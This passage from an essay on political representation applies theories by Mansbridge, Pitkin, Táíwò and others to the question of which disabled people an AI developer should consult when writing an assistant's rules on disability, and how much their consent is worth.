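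On the achieved version, a developer cannot pick one disabled person and assume that she will know what to say. The woman on the ward, who has been disabled for three weeks, is in the relevant position but has had no time to compare her life with other people's or to work out which of her difficulties come from the injury and which from the building. Someone who has spent years in a disabled people's organisation is more likely to have done this. The achieved version also leaves some room for outsiders, who can learn from the group's analysis without having lived through what prompted it.

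In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young takes a more modest view than some standpoint theorists, denying that disadvantaged people are "epistemically privileged" because they too can exaggerate, mistake causes and blame the wrong people. She thinks every position gives a partial view, which people correct by hearing criticism from others. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Susan Wendell, disabled people explain how buildings and jobs are designed for people with certain abilities, and everybody learns to see their surroundings differently.

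This also answers Goodin's proposal that we deliberate by imagining people who are absent. Young thinks that trying to set aside one's own position in private is "notoriously unreliable", because people cannot tell which assumptions they have carried over. Real people can object, and having to answer them also changes what others are willing to say. Disabled people are unlikely to accept "This rule would save us trouble" as a reason, so staff who have to face them must explain why the rule is fair.

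If Young is right, disabled people should take part, but so should others. A doctor may know that some complications are more common than a disabled panel member believes, and a relative who provides care may see burdens that neither has noticed.

### Nothing about us without us

The disability movement turned this kind of argument into a demand. "Nothing about us without us" became widely known in the 1990s, partly through a 1998 book of that title by the American activist James Charlton, who had heard the slogan from disabled activists in South Africa. The demand covers both knowledge and power. For much of the twentieth century, doctors, charities and officials decided where many disabled people lived, whether they went to school and sometimes whether they could have children. Many of those making the decisions believed they were helping, as in the situation Mill described.

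Activists also argued that the professionals had misunderstood the problem, because the professionals looked for treatments when many disabled people were more concerned about buildings they could not enter and employers who would not hire them. But disabled people could demand a say even if the professionals were right, since adults normally expect a say in decisions about their own lives even when somebody else would decide better. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires governments to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively, through the organisations that represent them, in decisions that concern them. The committee that monitors the convention distinguishes organisations *of* disabled people, which disabled people run, from organisations *for* them, so a government could not meet the requirement by consulting only a charity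 run by donors and non-disabled trustees, however good the charity's advice.

The slogan rules out deciding without disabled people, but it does not bar others from speaking. A doctor who argues for a position he worked out with disabled people does not obviously violate it.

### Could members speak for anyone else?

Some people go further and hold that no outsider can ever represent a group. The political theorist Jean Elshtain thought that the politics of group difference leads to this view. In a passage that Young quotes and disputes, Elshtain describes a world in which a white person, by definition, cannot "get" what a Black person says.

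If experience were such a barrier, it would presumably work in both directions. A disabled member of parliament could represent her disabled constituents but not the others, and a disabled panel member would have nothing to contribute to a discussion of children or religious users. Anyone who wanted to keep disabled people out of general positions of power could use this as an excuse. Mansbridge, who defends descriptive representation in some circumstances, counts this among its dangers.

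One reply is that the barrier to understanding is mainly one-way. A wheelchair user lives among people who walk, reads their books and uses their buildings, so she may understand their lives far better than they understand hers. This reply has some merit, but her understanding of people who walk does not help her represent other disadvantaged groups, since she learns little about being deaf or a refugee from using a wheelchair.

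The strong view also makes it hard to say who counts as an insider. Disabled women may have experiences that disabled men lack, and poor disabled women may have experiences that richer disabled women lack. If every such difference prevents representation, each person can represent only herself. Young notes that geographic representation has the same problem, because the residents of a large city district may have even less in common than the members of an ethnic group. She concludes that no representative can be a copy of the people she represents. We should instead ask whether the representative maintains a real connection with them.

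The case for presence assumes that people can learn from someone whose life is unlike their own. Most of the staff who will decide on the disability rule are probably not disabled. If outsiders could not understand disabled people at all, there would be little point in disabled people explaining anything to them.

Young claims only that a perspective is harder to grasp from outside. This supports the weaker view that outsiders can often understand a group's concerns when members explain them, but cannot be relied on to think of those concerns unprompted or to notice when they have misunderstood. That view seems to me much easier to defend than the strong one. Experiments are needed to find out how often outsiders misunderstand. If they often do, the developer needs disabled people at the meetings where staff decide what to ask and at those where they change the wording, though the doctor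 could still present much of the argument in between.

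## The case for shared experience under certain conditions

If outsiders can often understand a group but sometimes miss what matters to it, a developer needs a way to tell when they are likely to miss it. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) answers the title question with a contingent "yes". She thinks descriptive representatives bring large benefits in some circumstances and small ones in others, so people should look at the circumstances before they accept the drawbacks.

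She judges descriptive representation mainly by whether it promotes a group's substantive interests, and accepts that resemblance alone guarantees little. When the political scientist Irene Diamond studied the New Hampshire legislature in the 1970s, it had a higher proportion of women than any other state's, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little desire for a political career.

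### Left-handers and surgical instruments

Critics of descriptive representation often ask where the list of represented groups would end. In 1981 James Morone and Theodore Marmor objected to an American law that required health advisory boards to mirror the local population. They wrote that representing left-handers or redheads goes against common sense. Mansbridge replies that left-handers should have representatives for some decisions, depending on the subject and on whether the body is aggregating or deliberating.

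When a legislature votes on a conflict of interests, each interest should have power in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Casting such a vote does not require shared experience. For example, a right-handed member can vote for left-handers' interests as well as a left-handed member can, and has enough reason to do so if he would lose his seat by ignoring them. But a left-handed member will usually work harder on a bill that needs drafting and supporters.

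Suppose a committee is discussing a design for surgical instruments. A right-handed surgeon can learn a lot from left-handed colleagues and arrive with a list of their complaints. But if somebody proposes a new grip halfway through the meeting, a left-handed surgeon can pick up the prototype and feel that the catch is on the wrong side. This gives left-handers a claim to a seat that doesn't apply when the committee discusses hospital parking.

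The argument about aggregation relies on elections, which AI companies do not have. Staff who neglect a small group do not lose their jobs, and the group has too few members to hurt revenue by leaving. But a company that only wants to count preferences can ask people directly, as OpenAI did in its ranking exercise, so nobody has to vote on another person's behalf.

### Mistrust

Mansbridge's first condition is mistrust that hinders communication. A history of domination tends to make the dominant group inattentive and the subordinate group suspicious. People may then tell an outsider less, and the outsider may misread what they do say. A representative who has had similar experiences can often understand a brief remark that an outsider would need explained.

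Claudine Gay found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes looked for the same pattern among women and did not find it. Mansbridge infers that the barriers between men and women may be lower than those of race or class, so this condition does not apply equally to every disadvantaged group. *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), her response to several essays on the original article, adds David Broockman's finding that Black politicians are more likely to respond to Black citizens from outside their districts who ask for help.

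Mansbridge calls this kind of relationship surrogate representation, because the legislator acts for people who could not vote for him. An aide to Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas, said Leland had to be the Black congressman "for the entire Southwest". The idea resembles Burke's virtual representation, but it also covers bargaining between groups and preferences that change. A surrogate does not have to belong to the group, but Mansbridge thinks membership is often most useful in this role, because people who mistrust their own representative can look for someone like themselves elsewhere. Anyone who speaks for users at an AI company is in a similar position but, unlike Leland, has no voters of their own.

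Her main example of mistrust is the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed addition to the US Constitution that would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, arguably the progressive senator most sympathetic to the amendment, suggested a different wording based on the Fourteenth Amendment, which the activists rejected as too weak. They already distrusted Bayh, and his choice of a young male aide, who reportedly described them as "hysterical", deepened their distrust. Mansbridge doubts that the new wording would have weakened the amendment. She thinks it would have removed much of the uncertainty about its meaning, and that uncertainty later became one of the main reasons too few states ratified it.

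According to Mansbridge, the activists would have turned to a powerful progressive woman in the Senate if there had been one. Such a senator would almost certainly have chosen a better aide and might have persuaded the activists to accept the new wording, which would very probably have led to ratification. This is conjecture, and each step depends on the one before. Mansbridge allows that the activists and the senator might have talked it over and kept the original text. A male senator with a more tactful aide might also have succeeded. The example also concerns women, for whom Haynes found no difference in contact. Still, it is a plausible case of a sympathetic outsider who had good advice but could not get the group to consider it.

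### Interests that have not yet taken shape

Mansbridge's second condition is that interests are uncrystallized, as many were in Eastern and Central Europe after the fall of communism. Voters cannot instruct a representative on an issue that nobody has raised, so they may do best to choose someone whose life resembles theirs and expect her to react to new issues much as they would. In 1981 a rural Illinois legislator who had not asked his constituents about the Equal Rights Amendment told Mansbridge that he knew what they thought of it because they had grown up and worked as he had.

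Shared experience also affects what representatives notice. Women legislators have usually been the ones to raise sexual harassment and violence against women. Senator Carol Moseley-Braun, then the Senate's only Black member, objected to a Confederate flag design that her colleagues would otherwise have let through. These examples would be stronger evidence if we also knew how often members had failed to notice something that mattered to their group.

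Nash's criticism of presence applies here too. If a group has not yet worked out what it wants, a member who joins a panel may not have worked it out either. In 2023 Mansbridge gave more attention to how members can work this out together. She recommended separate meetings where people who share important experiences can develop ideas and support each other before they face a less friendly audience, and gave the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress as an example. When a new question comes up, a developer may therefore learn more by paying for a few such meetings than by asking one disabled adviser for her immediate opinion.

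### Fitness to rule and legitimacy

The other two conditions concern benefits that people may gain even if the decision stays the same. If a country once denied a group the vote, people may take the group's absence from government as a sign that its members are unfit to govern. Mansbridge compares this with sport. Most American women used to expect to be poor athletes, and the growth of women's teams changed what people expected even of women who never played. She cares most about the effect on advantaged people, since they have more power. But a group that demands seats because of past exclusion has to draw attention to its disadvantage while asking others to treat it as an equal.

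The fourth condition is low legitimacy, which here means that group members do not accept an institution's right to decide. Seeing people like themselves take part may help them accept it. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2023), in *Exclusion by Design*, cite their own earlier survey, in which respondents considered all-male decision-making bodies less legitimate than gender-balanced ones.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. Mansbridge cites a study of American city councils that gained Black and Mexican American members after changing from citywide to district elections. The cities had too little money for the new members to achieve many large benefits, yet constituents seemed more satisfied. But members from low-income districts also did more to help people with personal problems and city services, which may explain the satisfaction. In 2023 she accepted Katherine Tate's point that Black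 constituents feel better represented by Black representatives but don't trust the larger political system more as a result.

Both benefits require other people to know who is taking part. A disabled adviser who signs a nondisclosure agreement may improve a rule, but she will not change what the public thinks disabled people can do. Greater legitimacy can also do harm. If a company could get disabled users to accept a bad rule by publishing a photograph of a disabled adviser, those users would be worse off than if they had kept objecting.

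### How many members are enough

In theory, one member of a group is enough for deliberation, because a fact or argument has to come up only once. In practice, Mansbridge gives four reasons why a disadvantaged group may need more:

- Several members can develop ideas together that none of them would have had alone, especially ideas that go against the prevailing view. She calls this synergy.
- Members may be unwilling to state an unpopular view until there is a critical mass of them, and others may not believe that the view is widely held if they hear it from one person.
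- Committees often settle the important details, so a group needs enough members to be on the ones that matter.
- Members disagree with each other, and one person cannot easily present the whole range of their views.

She considers this last reason the most important. In her example, one Black congressman, William Gray, declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee. Another, George Crockett, condemned the State Department for refusing a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat. Having both men in Congress represented Black Americans better than having either alone would have.

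The point about committees also applies to AI companies. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide prepared for a workshop of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, divides work on chatbots into model training, product design and policy. An adviser who comments only on the written policy will not be there when product designers decide what a user in distress sees first.

Mansbridge concludes that a group will usually want seats in proportion to its numbers. She allows in a footnote that a useful perspective should have a representative even when proportionality would give it none. Her four reasons also apply to very small groups. For the disability rule, those reasons might justify half a dozen seats for people with severe spinal injuries, however rare such injuries are.

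### Essentialism and the choice of groups

Mansbridge takes essentialism more seriously than Phillips does, and considers it the greatest drawback of selective descriptive representation. If only women can represent women, it seems to follow that any woman can represent all of them. In practice, the better-off members of a group often define what it wants. For example, feminist organisations that appealed to "sisterhood" mostly described it in terms of white middle-class women's concerns. Mansbridge lists other drawbacks, including weaker ties across a nation and voters who stop checking on a representative because she is like them.

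She tries to limit the danger by basing a group's claim on its history instead of its nature. She suggests three screening questions:

1. Does the existing process give the group fewer representatives than chance would, in a way that suggests someone is silencing it?
2. Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves?
3. Is there evidence that dominant groups ever intentionally made it difficult or illegal for them to do so?

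If all three answers are yes for a group, it is a good candidate for extra representation, and its claim ends when the barriers disappear. Mansbridge therefore preferred flexible arrangements, such as training for candidates and help with campaign costs, to permanent quotas.

The screening questions explain why women might qualify and redheads would not, without assuming that all women are alike. They help less once someone has chosen the group. An organiser still has to decide which disabled people to invite, and the rest of a panel may treat one of them as the voice of all disabled people. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI systems' depictions of social groups, where members may disagree about whether a depiction is accurate and it is unclear who has the authority to decide. Inviting several members who disagree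 probably does more to counter essentialism than the questions, because their disagreement makes it hard to believe the group has a single view.

The questions also fit badly with Mansbridge's own example. Left-handers would probably fail the third, yet the committee on surgical instruments still needs them. A history of exclusion gives a group a claim to more seats across many decisions, but a panel writing one rule also needs people who know the rule's subject. For instance, users who became attached to a chatbot before a company withdrew it have no long history of exclusion, but they would have a lot to tell a panel on emotional reliance.

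### When the exclusion is deliberate

Mansbridge's examples mostly involve powerful people who would do better if they understood more. Clayton and colleagues call exclusion in such cases path-dependent, because it is left over from old laws and habits. They contrast it with bad-faith exclusion, in which people in power keep a group out because they do not want its interests represented. Their main example is the Republican Party under Donald Trump. They argue that such leaders may welcome a few members of the group who agree with them but will not be persuaded by appeals to the benefits of inclusion.

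For this reason they favour candidate quotas, which guarantee seats and make it more likely that some of those who fill them will challenge the leadership. They point out that Democrats in the House of Representatives went from 81 per cent male in 1999 to 62 per cent in 2020, while Republicans were still 94 per cent male, despite many programmes to train and recruit women. This difference does not by itself establish anyone's motives, since fewer Republican women may have wanted to run, for example.

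In her response, Mansbridge concedes that she did not sufficiently stress situations in which only power can counteract power, though she denies expecting dominant groups to learn without outside pressure. She is also now far more favourable to some quotas outside the United States. Research by Catalano Weeks suggests that people can come to see gender quotas as natural, and that they have the greatest effect in right-wing parties and on less settled issues such as parental leave. Mansbridge still thinks that legal quotas for other disadvantaged groups would be particularly hard to pass.

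She makes one clear exception to her conditions. If a treaty gives an Indigenous people a right to representation and does not violate human rights, members of that people should always fill the seats, and the four conditions are "close to irrelevant". Their claim then rests on an agreement and a history of injustice, so nobody has to show that they would improve the decisions.

AI companies could exclude people by oversight or deliberately. Staff who have never thought to ask a wheelchair user about a rule need little more than a reminder. But if a company drops a disabled adviser after she criticises a profitable feature, another invitation will not solve the problem. Disabled people would need an outside organisation to choose the advisers and some assurance that the company could not remove them.

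### Which groups mistrust AI companies

Mistrust of AI companies is common in the United States. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 8 per cent had quite a bit or a great deal. Pew found the same totals in August 2024. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 5 per cent of respondents thought organisations representing their interests were driving AI development.

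These results suggest that most people could use a representative who does not work for the company, but they do not single out particular groups. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) reports a survey of more than 700 Americans that compares groups. Disabled participants were significantly more negative about AI than non-disabled ones, particularly if they were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. But Black participants were more positive than white ones. *From tools to thieves* (2025) likewise found that women trusted AI less than men, while non-white participants trusted it more than white ones. A developer therefore cannot work out which groups mistrust AI from which groups have suffered discrimination.

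Both surveys asked about AI, but people may dislike a technology without distrusting the company's researchers, or the reverse. Mansbridge's condition is also narrower than general distrust. She notes that in surveys, Black Americans did not report more distrust of "the government" than white Americans, although they were less likely to contact a white representative. To apply her condition, a developer could test whether disabled people tell a disabled interviewer things they do not tell its own staff.

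### Which questions are still open

Some questions in AI design are old. Blind people have long explained why software must work with a screen reader, and an engineer who has never met a blind person can argue for this from published standards. Other questions exist only because the systems are new, such as whether an assistant that remembers past conversations should bring up a user's disability when she asks about holidays. Few disabled people can have a settled view on this, because few have used such an assistant for long.

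Guidance on suicide and self-harm involves both kinds of question. Saltz and Leibowicz found that most leading AI companies agree on giving users access to crisis resources, so almost anyone could argue for that part of a rule. The companies differ on what else to do. In early 2026, ChatGPT offered calming exercises, while Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

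People with lived experience told Saltz and Leibowicz that some avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. A designer without that fear might assume that showing a helpline number is always helpful. But clinicians also know about the fear, so they might have raised it too. Companies can consult both clinicians and people with lived experience. Anthropic relies partly on in-house experts to decide how Claude should respond in sensitive conversations, and has begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience to advise it.

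An adviser's experience may also help her notice faults that are easy to miss. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for personal advice, cites a finding by Scheuerman and colleagues that language models can seem to affirm trans people while repeating subtler forms of transphobia. A reviewer who checks only for insults would probably approve such an answer.

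### Applying the conditions to the disability rule

Disabled people meet Mansbridge's third condition fairly clearly, because others long made basic decisions for them. Mistrust is likely, though nobody has measured the kind relevant here. Legitimacy will depend on whether disabled users know and care how the company writes its rules, and many probably do not yet.

The second condition applies to some parts of the rule more than others. Doctors and disabled people have discussed life after spinal injury for decades, so the rehabilitation doctor can present much of what is known about treatment and complications. The question of what an AI assistant should tell someone who is alone at three in the morning, three weeks after an accident, is much newer. On that question, the developer has most to gain from people who have been through those weeks, and someone born with a disability has not.

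On Mansbridge's account, the developer should invite several people who were injured as adults, some of them poor or living alone, and give them time to talk among themselves before they meet the staff. It should include at least one of them when product designers choose the assistant's opening words. The doctor can explain the medical facts at the meeting with staff, and the developer could reasonably rely on him for a rule that covered only those facts.

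## Whether resemblance gives anyone the right to speak for a group

Suppose the developer takes this advice and pays six people who were injured as adults to help write the disability rule. They remember the first weeks after their injuries, and they disagree enough to cover a range of views. But the developer chose all six and can stop inviting any of them. Most disabled people will never learn who the six are, and the people they speak for cannot replace them if they agree to a bad rule.

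Those who hold the fourth position think the debate over resemblance overlooks who authorised the representatives, who can hold them to account and whether they have the power to change anything. Six typical members of a group could fail all three tests. A non-disabled lawyer might do better if a disabled people's organisation had hired her, told her what to argue for and could dismiss her.

### What a map of the public can do

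The position owes most to Pitkin's criticism of descriptive representation, whose earlier supporters often compared an assembly to a map. The French politician Mirabeau did so in 1789, saying that the copy must always have the same proportions as the original. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) uses Pitkin's discussion of this comparison to criticize current proposals for AI.

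Pitkin pointed out that no copy is complete, so the people who make it must decide what to leave out. Her more serious objection was that a body that merely resembles the public supplies information about what the public thinks but does not act for it, just as a map describes land without acting for it. Representation in this sense, she wrote, "entails neither authorization nor accountability". She also observed that people can answer for what they do but not for what they are. Disabled people could ask a panel member why she agreed to open with condolences, but they could not sensibly ask her to justify having a spinal injury.

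It follows that a purely descriptive representative has nothing to offer when the group has no opinion yet, which is when Mansbridge expects shared experience to help most. In her 1999 article, she replied that Pitkin separates talking from governing too sharply. Much of a legislature's work is deliberation, and members who improve a bill in committee are governing while they talk. A person who understands a group from the inside can therefore act for it through what she says. This is a good reply for a legislature, whose members vote on the bill after discussing it, but it works less well for a panel that only submits recommendations.

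### OpenAI's 2023 call

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defines this as a process in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome in a transparent way. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report within about five months.

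Farrell and Hahrie Han, a political scientist who studies how people organise, argue that such proposals offer democracy without the politics. Farrell's criticism of the call has three parts, which need separate answers.

Farrell objects first to the choice of questions. OpenAI listed eight, including when an assistant should give medical advice and when it should offer emotional support. He thinks AI companies find these questions a nuisance and would gladly hand them to someone else. Teams could also write their own questions, which weakens the objection a little, but the grants covered only the behaviour of models.

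That limit leads to his second complaint, that participants would not discuss who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money. OpenAI said it set the limit because it could test a change in a model's behaviour by comparing two versions. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address economic impact and the distribution of benefits, and said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. Still, a panel of disabled people working under this grant could have advised on how an assistant should talk to the woman on the ward, but not on whether the company should sell such an assistant to hospitals.

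Farrell's third point is that the results did not bind OpenAI, which said the experiments were not intended to be binding "at least for now". Nobody had authorized the participants to speak for the public, and they would not report back to it. A group would probably have dissolved by the time members of the public heard its recommendations and wanted to complain.

Farrell does not think the people behind such projects are insincere. His explanation, which he calls highly speculative, is that engineers spend their careers building imperfect but usable models of complicated things, so building a small panel that approximates the public looks to them like a familiar problem. More cynical people may like panels because a company can ignore them.

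In a footnote to the call, OpenAI wrote that questions involving minorities might require more participants from those minorities. But adding participants is of limited use when the majority decides. OpenAI's summary of the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports that one team's sessions always included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop assistants answering certain questions, and that majority voting produced outcomes they strongly disagreed with. Unlike people who lose an election, these participants had no later vote to organise for.

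David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a contrasting case, the development of an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. An early proposal would have favoured patients who stood to gain the most years of life, which counted against older people, and it met strong objections. Agreement took about ten years, and some people disliked the result. But the same groups met repeatedly, and patients could see what happened to their objections. Few AI companies would wait that long for a rule, and many of their systems would be obsolete by then.

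Under Pitkin's argument, an advisory panel is still useful, because a developer who knows little about disabled people's lives needs information. But after consulting six disabled people, the developer can claim only that it listened to them, not that disabled people as a group agreed to the rule.

### The members who reach the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has a different worry, about how people come to be available for such a panel. Researchers on foreign aid use "elite capture" to describe the better-off members of a community taking control of benefits meant for everyone. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and the book *Elite Capture* (2022), Táíwò applies the term to identity politics. He describes a white colleague who thought that he, as a Black man, was better placed than she was to write a piece. He points out that he had advantages many of the people she had in mind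 lacked, and that these helped explain why he was there for her to ask.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that one in ten people with a severe spinal injury has a degree, reliable care and free weekdays, and that these people are twenty times as likely as the others to apply for a place on the developer's panel. They would make up about 69 per cent of the applicants. Even if the developer chose among the applicants at random, most of the panel could be people who live unusually comfortably for someone with their injury.

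Táíwò also criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present, which may look respectful but can let everyone else avoid responsibility for the decision. He contrasts this with Flint, Michigan, where officials assured residents that their tap water was safe when it contained lead. Residents needed clean pipes more than they needed people to listen respectfully. They organised, worked with scientists who tested the water, and forced the authorities to respond. The scientists could help without living in Flint, as long as they worked with residents.

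The developer can reduce elite capture by paying for carers and transport, meeting in the evening, and recruiting through rehabilitation wards and care homes. These measures cannot eliminate it, and the assistant's answers may matter most to people who are too ill or isolated to take part.

Members can also change once they have a seat. In *Descriptive Representation under Group Conflict Scenarios*, Tate (2023) argues that women and minority politicians come under pressure to moderate their positions. She found that Black members of Congress who later ran for statewide office were more moderate than those who did not. Moderates may have been more likely to run, but a politician who needs votes from a wider electorate has a reason to speak differently, as does a disabled adviser who hopes for a job at the AI company they advise.

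### When someone speaks for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff considers whether people should speak only for themselves, which may seem right if members are often atypical and can be drawn away from their group. She takes this worry seriously because a speaker's social position affects what her words mean to listeners, and privileged people have often made matters worse by speaking for less privileged ones. She discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were taking up attention that their own work needed. Cameron agreed.

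Alcoff rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves. Staying silent about an injustice also affects its victims, and people may do it mainly to avoid criticism. The rule also assumes that a person can describe her own life without describing anyone else's. A panel member who says "I was glad nobody told me the statistics" is reporting her own experience, but the developer will treat it as evidence about others.

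Alcoff instead suggests what speakers should examine before and after they speak:

- why they want to speak, and whether it is partly a wish to be in charge
- how their position affects what they say and how others will hear it
- whether they are open to criticism and will take responsibility for what they said
- what their words actually do, whatever they meant by them

These tests apply to members and outsiders alike. The rehabilitation doctor might fail the first if he is used to speaking for patients and has never wondered why. The panel member might fail the third if she has signed an agreement that stops her from telling other disabled people what she recommended. However, Alcoff relies largely on speakers being conscientious enough to ask themselves these questions, and disabled people need some way to deal with those who do not.

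### Choosing among possible representatives

In *Preferable Descriptive Representatives* (2002), the political theorist Suzanne Dovi asked whether those choosing a representative should accept just any woman, Black person or Latino, and answered that some are better than others. The preferable ones have strong mutual relationships with the dispossessed members of their group, meaning those whom even the rest of the group tends to leave out. A representative must recognise these people as part of her group and share aims with them, and they must recognise her as part of theirs.

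Suppose the developer has one place left and two candidates with similar injuries. One has written a successful memoir, and the other runs a telephone line that newly injured people use, many of them poor or living in institutions. Both would qualify by resemblance, and the developer might prefer the author because the public knows her. By Dovi's criterion the second candidate is better, because people outside the usual circle already turn to her and can tell her when she is wrong. The developer can ask the callers whether this is true.

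Whenever a company invites someone to represent disabled people, it decides who is a good representative, so it might as well use a defensible standard. Some people will object that a company has no business making that decision. It would be better to answer them by letting disabled people apply the standard themselves.

In *The Politics of Non-Presence*, Dovi argues that Phillips conflates representation with accountability. She also thinks that representing a group's interests requires influence from outside an institution, and that fair representation may require those who are overrepresented to give up seats. For the disability rule, this implies that campaigners who decline to join the panel and criticise the company in public may be doing as much for disabled people as those who join. It also implies that six disabled advisers will have little influence if sixty staff can overrule them.

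### What authorization leaves out

Authorization also has weaknesses. Mark B. Brown, a political theorist who writes about citizen panels, treats democratic representation as a combination of five elements: authorization, accountability, participation, expertise and resemblance. A representative can be strong in some and weak in others. For example, the elected chair of a disability charity may have been disabled from birth and know little about becoming disabled later in life. Perhaps only a few hundred members voted for her, and none had heard of AI assistants at the time.

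Many affected groups also have nobody to authorize to speak for them. People injured last month have no organization, and by the time they formed one they would no longer be newly injured. If only authorized speakers may be heard, companies will listen to well-organized groups and neglect the rest, which would be a poor result for a theory concerned with power.

It seems more reasonable to require more authorization as the speaker's power grows. Anyone may tell the developer that an answer is hurtful, because the developer can check the claim and reject it. Someone who negotiates on behalf of disabled people, or whose agreement the company will cite as theirs, needs a mandate from them. Under this rule, the six advisers can do a lot of useful work as long as nobody treats their consent as the group's.

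### Experiments on acceptance

Defenders of descriptive representation might reply that ordinary people care about resemblance, and that this alone confers some legitimacy. Several experiments support the first claim.

*All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) summarises an experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read an invented newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing penalties for sexual harassment. In different versions, the committee was all male or half women, and it raised or lowered the penalties. Respondents of both sexes and both main parties considered the process more legitimate when women took part, whatever the committee decided. The same was true of a separate group who read about penalties for mistreating farm animals.

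*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2025) reports a larger study that the same researchers later ran in 12 democracies. They surveyed more than 17,000 people and analysed the answers of 13,274. This time an eight-member city council always made the same decision, to require training for certain employees. The council was either all men or half women, and one of the two mixed versions was elected under a rule that parties must run equal numbers of men and women. The table shows how much higher respondents rated the mixed councils than the all-male one, in standard deviations.

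| Training topic and what respondents rated | Mixed council | Mixed council elected under a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment: the decision | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Sexual harassment: the procedure | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Treatment of farm animals: the decision | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Treatment of farm animals: the procedure | 0.70 | 0.65 |

An effect of 0.85 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who read about the mixed council rated the procedure higher than about 80 per cent of those who read about the all-male one. In most countries, the quota reduced the benefit only slightly. In the United States and Britain, though, respondents thought a quota-elected council's decision no more legitimate than an all-male council's.

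The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference between the ratings of procedure and of decisions. One of the three questions about procedure began by asking respondents to think about "the gender composition of the council", and in three countries it was the only procedure question asked. That prompt presumably led respondents to give gender more weight. The questions about the decision had no such prompt, so the smaller figures may be a better guide to how people react when they read the news.

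In Norway, too, people were more willing to accept a decision from a group of people like themselves. Arnesen and Peters (2017) found this in *The Legitimacy of Representation*, a survey experiment comparing the effects of who the decision-makers are, how they are selected and what they decide. This preference may have less to do with fairness than it seems. *Where you sit is where you stand*, an experiment on politicians' education, found strong evidence that people favour representatives with a similar education to their own, but limited evidence that they value such a match for society as a whole.

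Respondents in these experiments judged public bodies, most of them elected, that had the authority to decide. None of the experiments concerned a company, so it is unknown whether disabled users would respond the same way to six advisers picked by an AI developer.

### How a balanced panel can make a bad decision look fair

In the first American experiment, respondents read that a committee had either raised or lowered the penalties for harassment. The presence of women on the committee changed opinions of the decision itself only when it lowered the penalties. Respondents, especially men, thought this decision, the worse one for women, was more legitimate when a mixed committee had made it than when an all-male committee had.

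A British experiment shows the same effect on issues that divide women. *Descriptive Representation and Voter Evaluations of Decision-making Bodies*, by Reidinger, Leemann and Slapin, describes the experiment, in which a parliamentary committee decides on three policies. In 2023, more than 10,000 people rated the fairness of the process on a ten-point scale. When the committee refused to introduce sick leave for women during their periods, respondents rated the process 1.16 points fairer if the committee had equal numbers of men and women than if men dominated it. When the committee granted the leave, the difference was 0.55 points. Even respondents who had wanted the leave rated the refusal about one point fairer when it came from a balanced committee.

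Respondents thought a committee dominated by women was 0.41 points less fair than a male-dominated one when it granted the leave, but 1.25 points fairer when it refused. Apparently many people trust members of a group more when they refuse the group a benefit than when they grant it one. A panel made up mostly of disabled people might face the same suspicion if it recommended something that cost other users money.

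The refusal of leave was not clearly against women's interests, since 42 per cent of the women surveyed opposed the policy. Agerberg and Wängnerud, in *Does descriptive representation legitimize anti-feminist politics?*, discuss the possible "dark side" of including women. In their experiments in the United States and Sweden, respondents' prior views of the policy affected their judgement of the result more than the make-up of the committee did.

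Acceptance is an attitude, which a survey can measure. Legitimacy in the moral sense is the right to make the decision, and people can be mistaken about who has it. They may accept a rule because they are badly informed or have given up, or reject one that a fair process produced. The psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that people care so much about fair procedures that others can exploit them with procedures that only appear fair.

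Respondents in the experiments knew how many women sat on a council but not what any of them had said. Whether the four women had written the decision or had objected to it and lost, respondents would have read the same article and given the same ratings.

If disabled advisers saw a rule and did not object, their silence is some evidence that the rule is acceptable. But it is good evidence only if they were free to object and others would have heard about it. A developer who picks agreeable advisers and binds them to secrecy gets the same gain in public acceptance, but disabled people can learn almost nothing from the advisers' silence. The developer could make the advisers' agreement better evidence by publishing any dissent alongside the rule and explaining publicly why it rejected any of their advice.

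## How well outsiders judge a group's interests

Advisers who are free to dissent are most useful when they know something the company's staff do not. Researchers can test whether outsiders such as the rehabilitation doctor would know it too. They ask people to predict what others think or feel, then compare the predictions with those people's own reports.

### Imagining a view and asking for it

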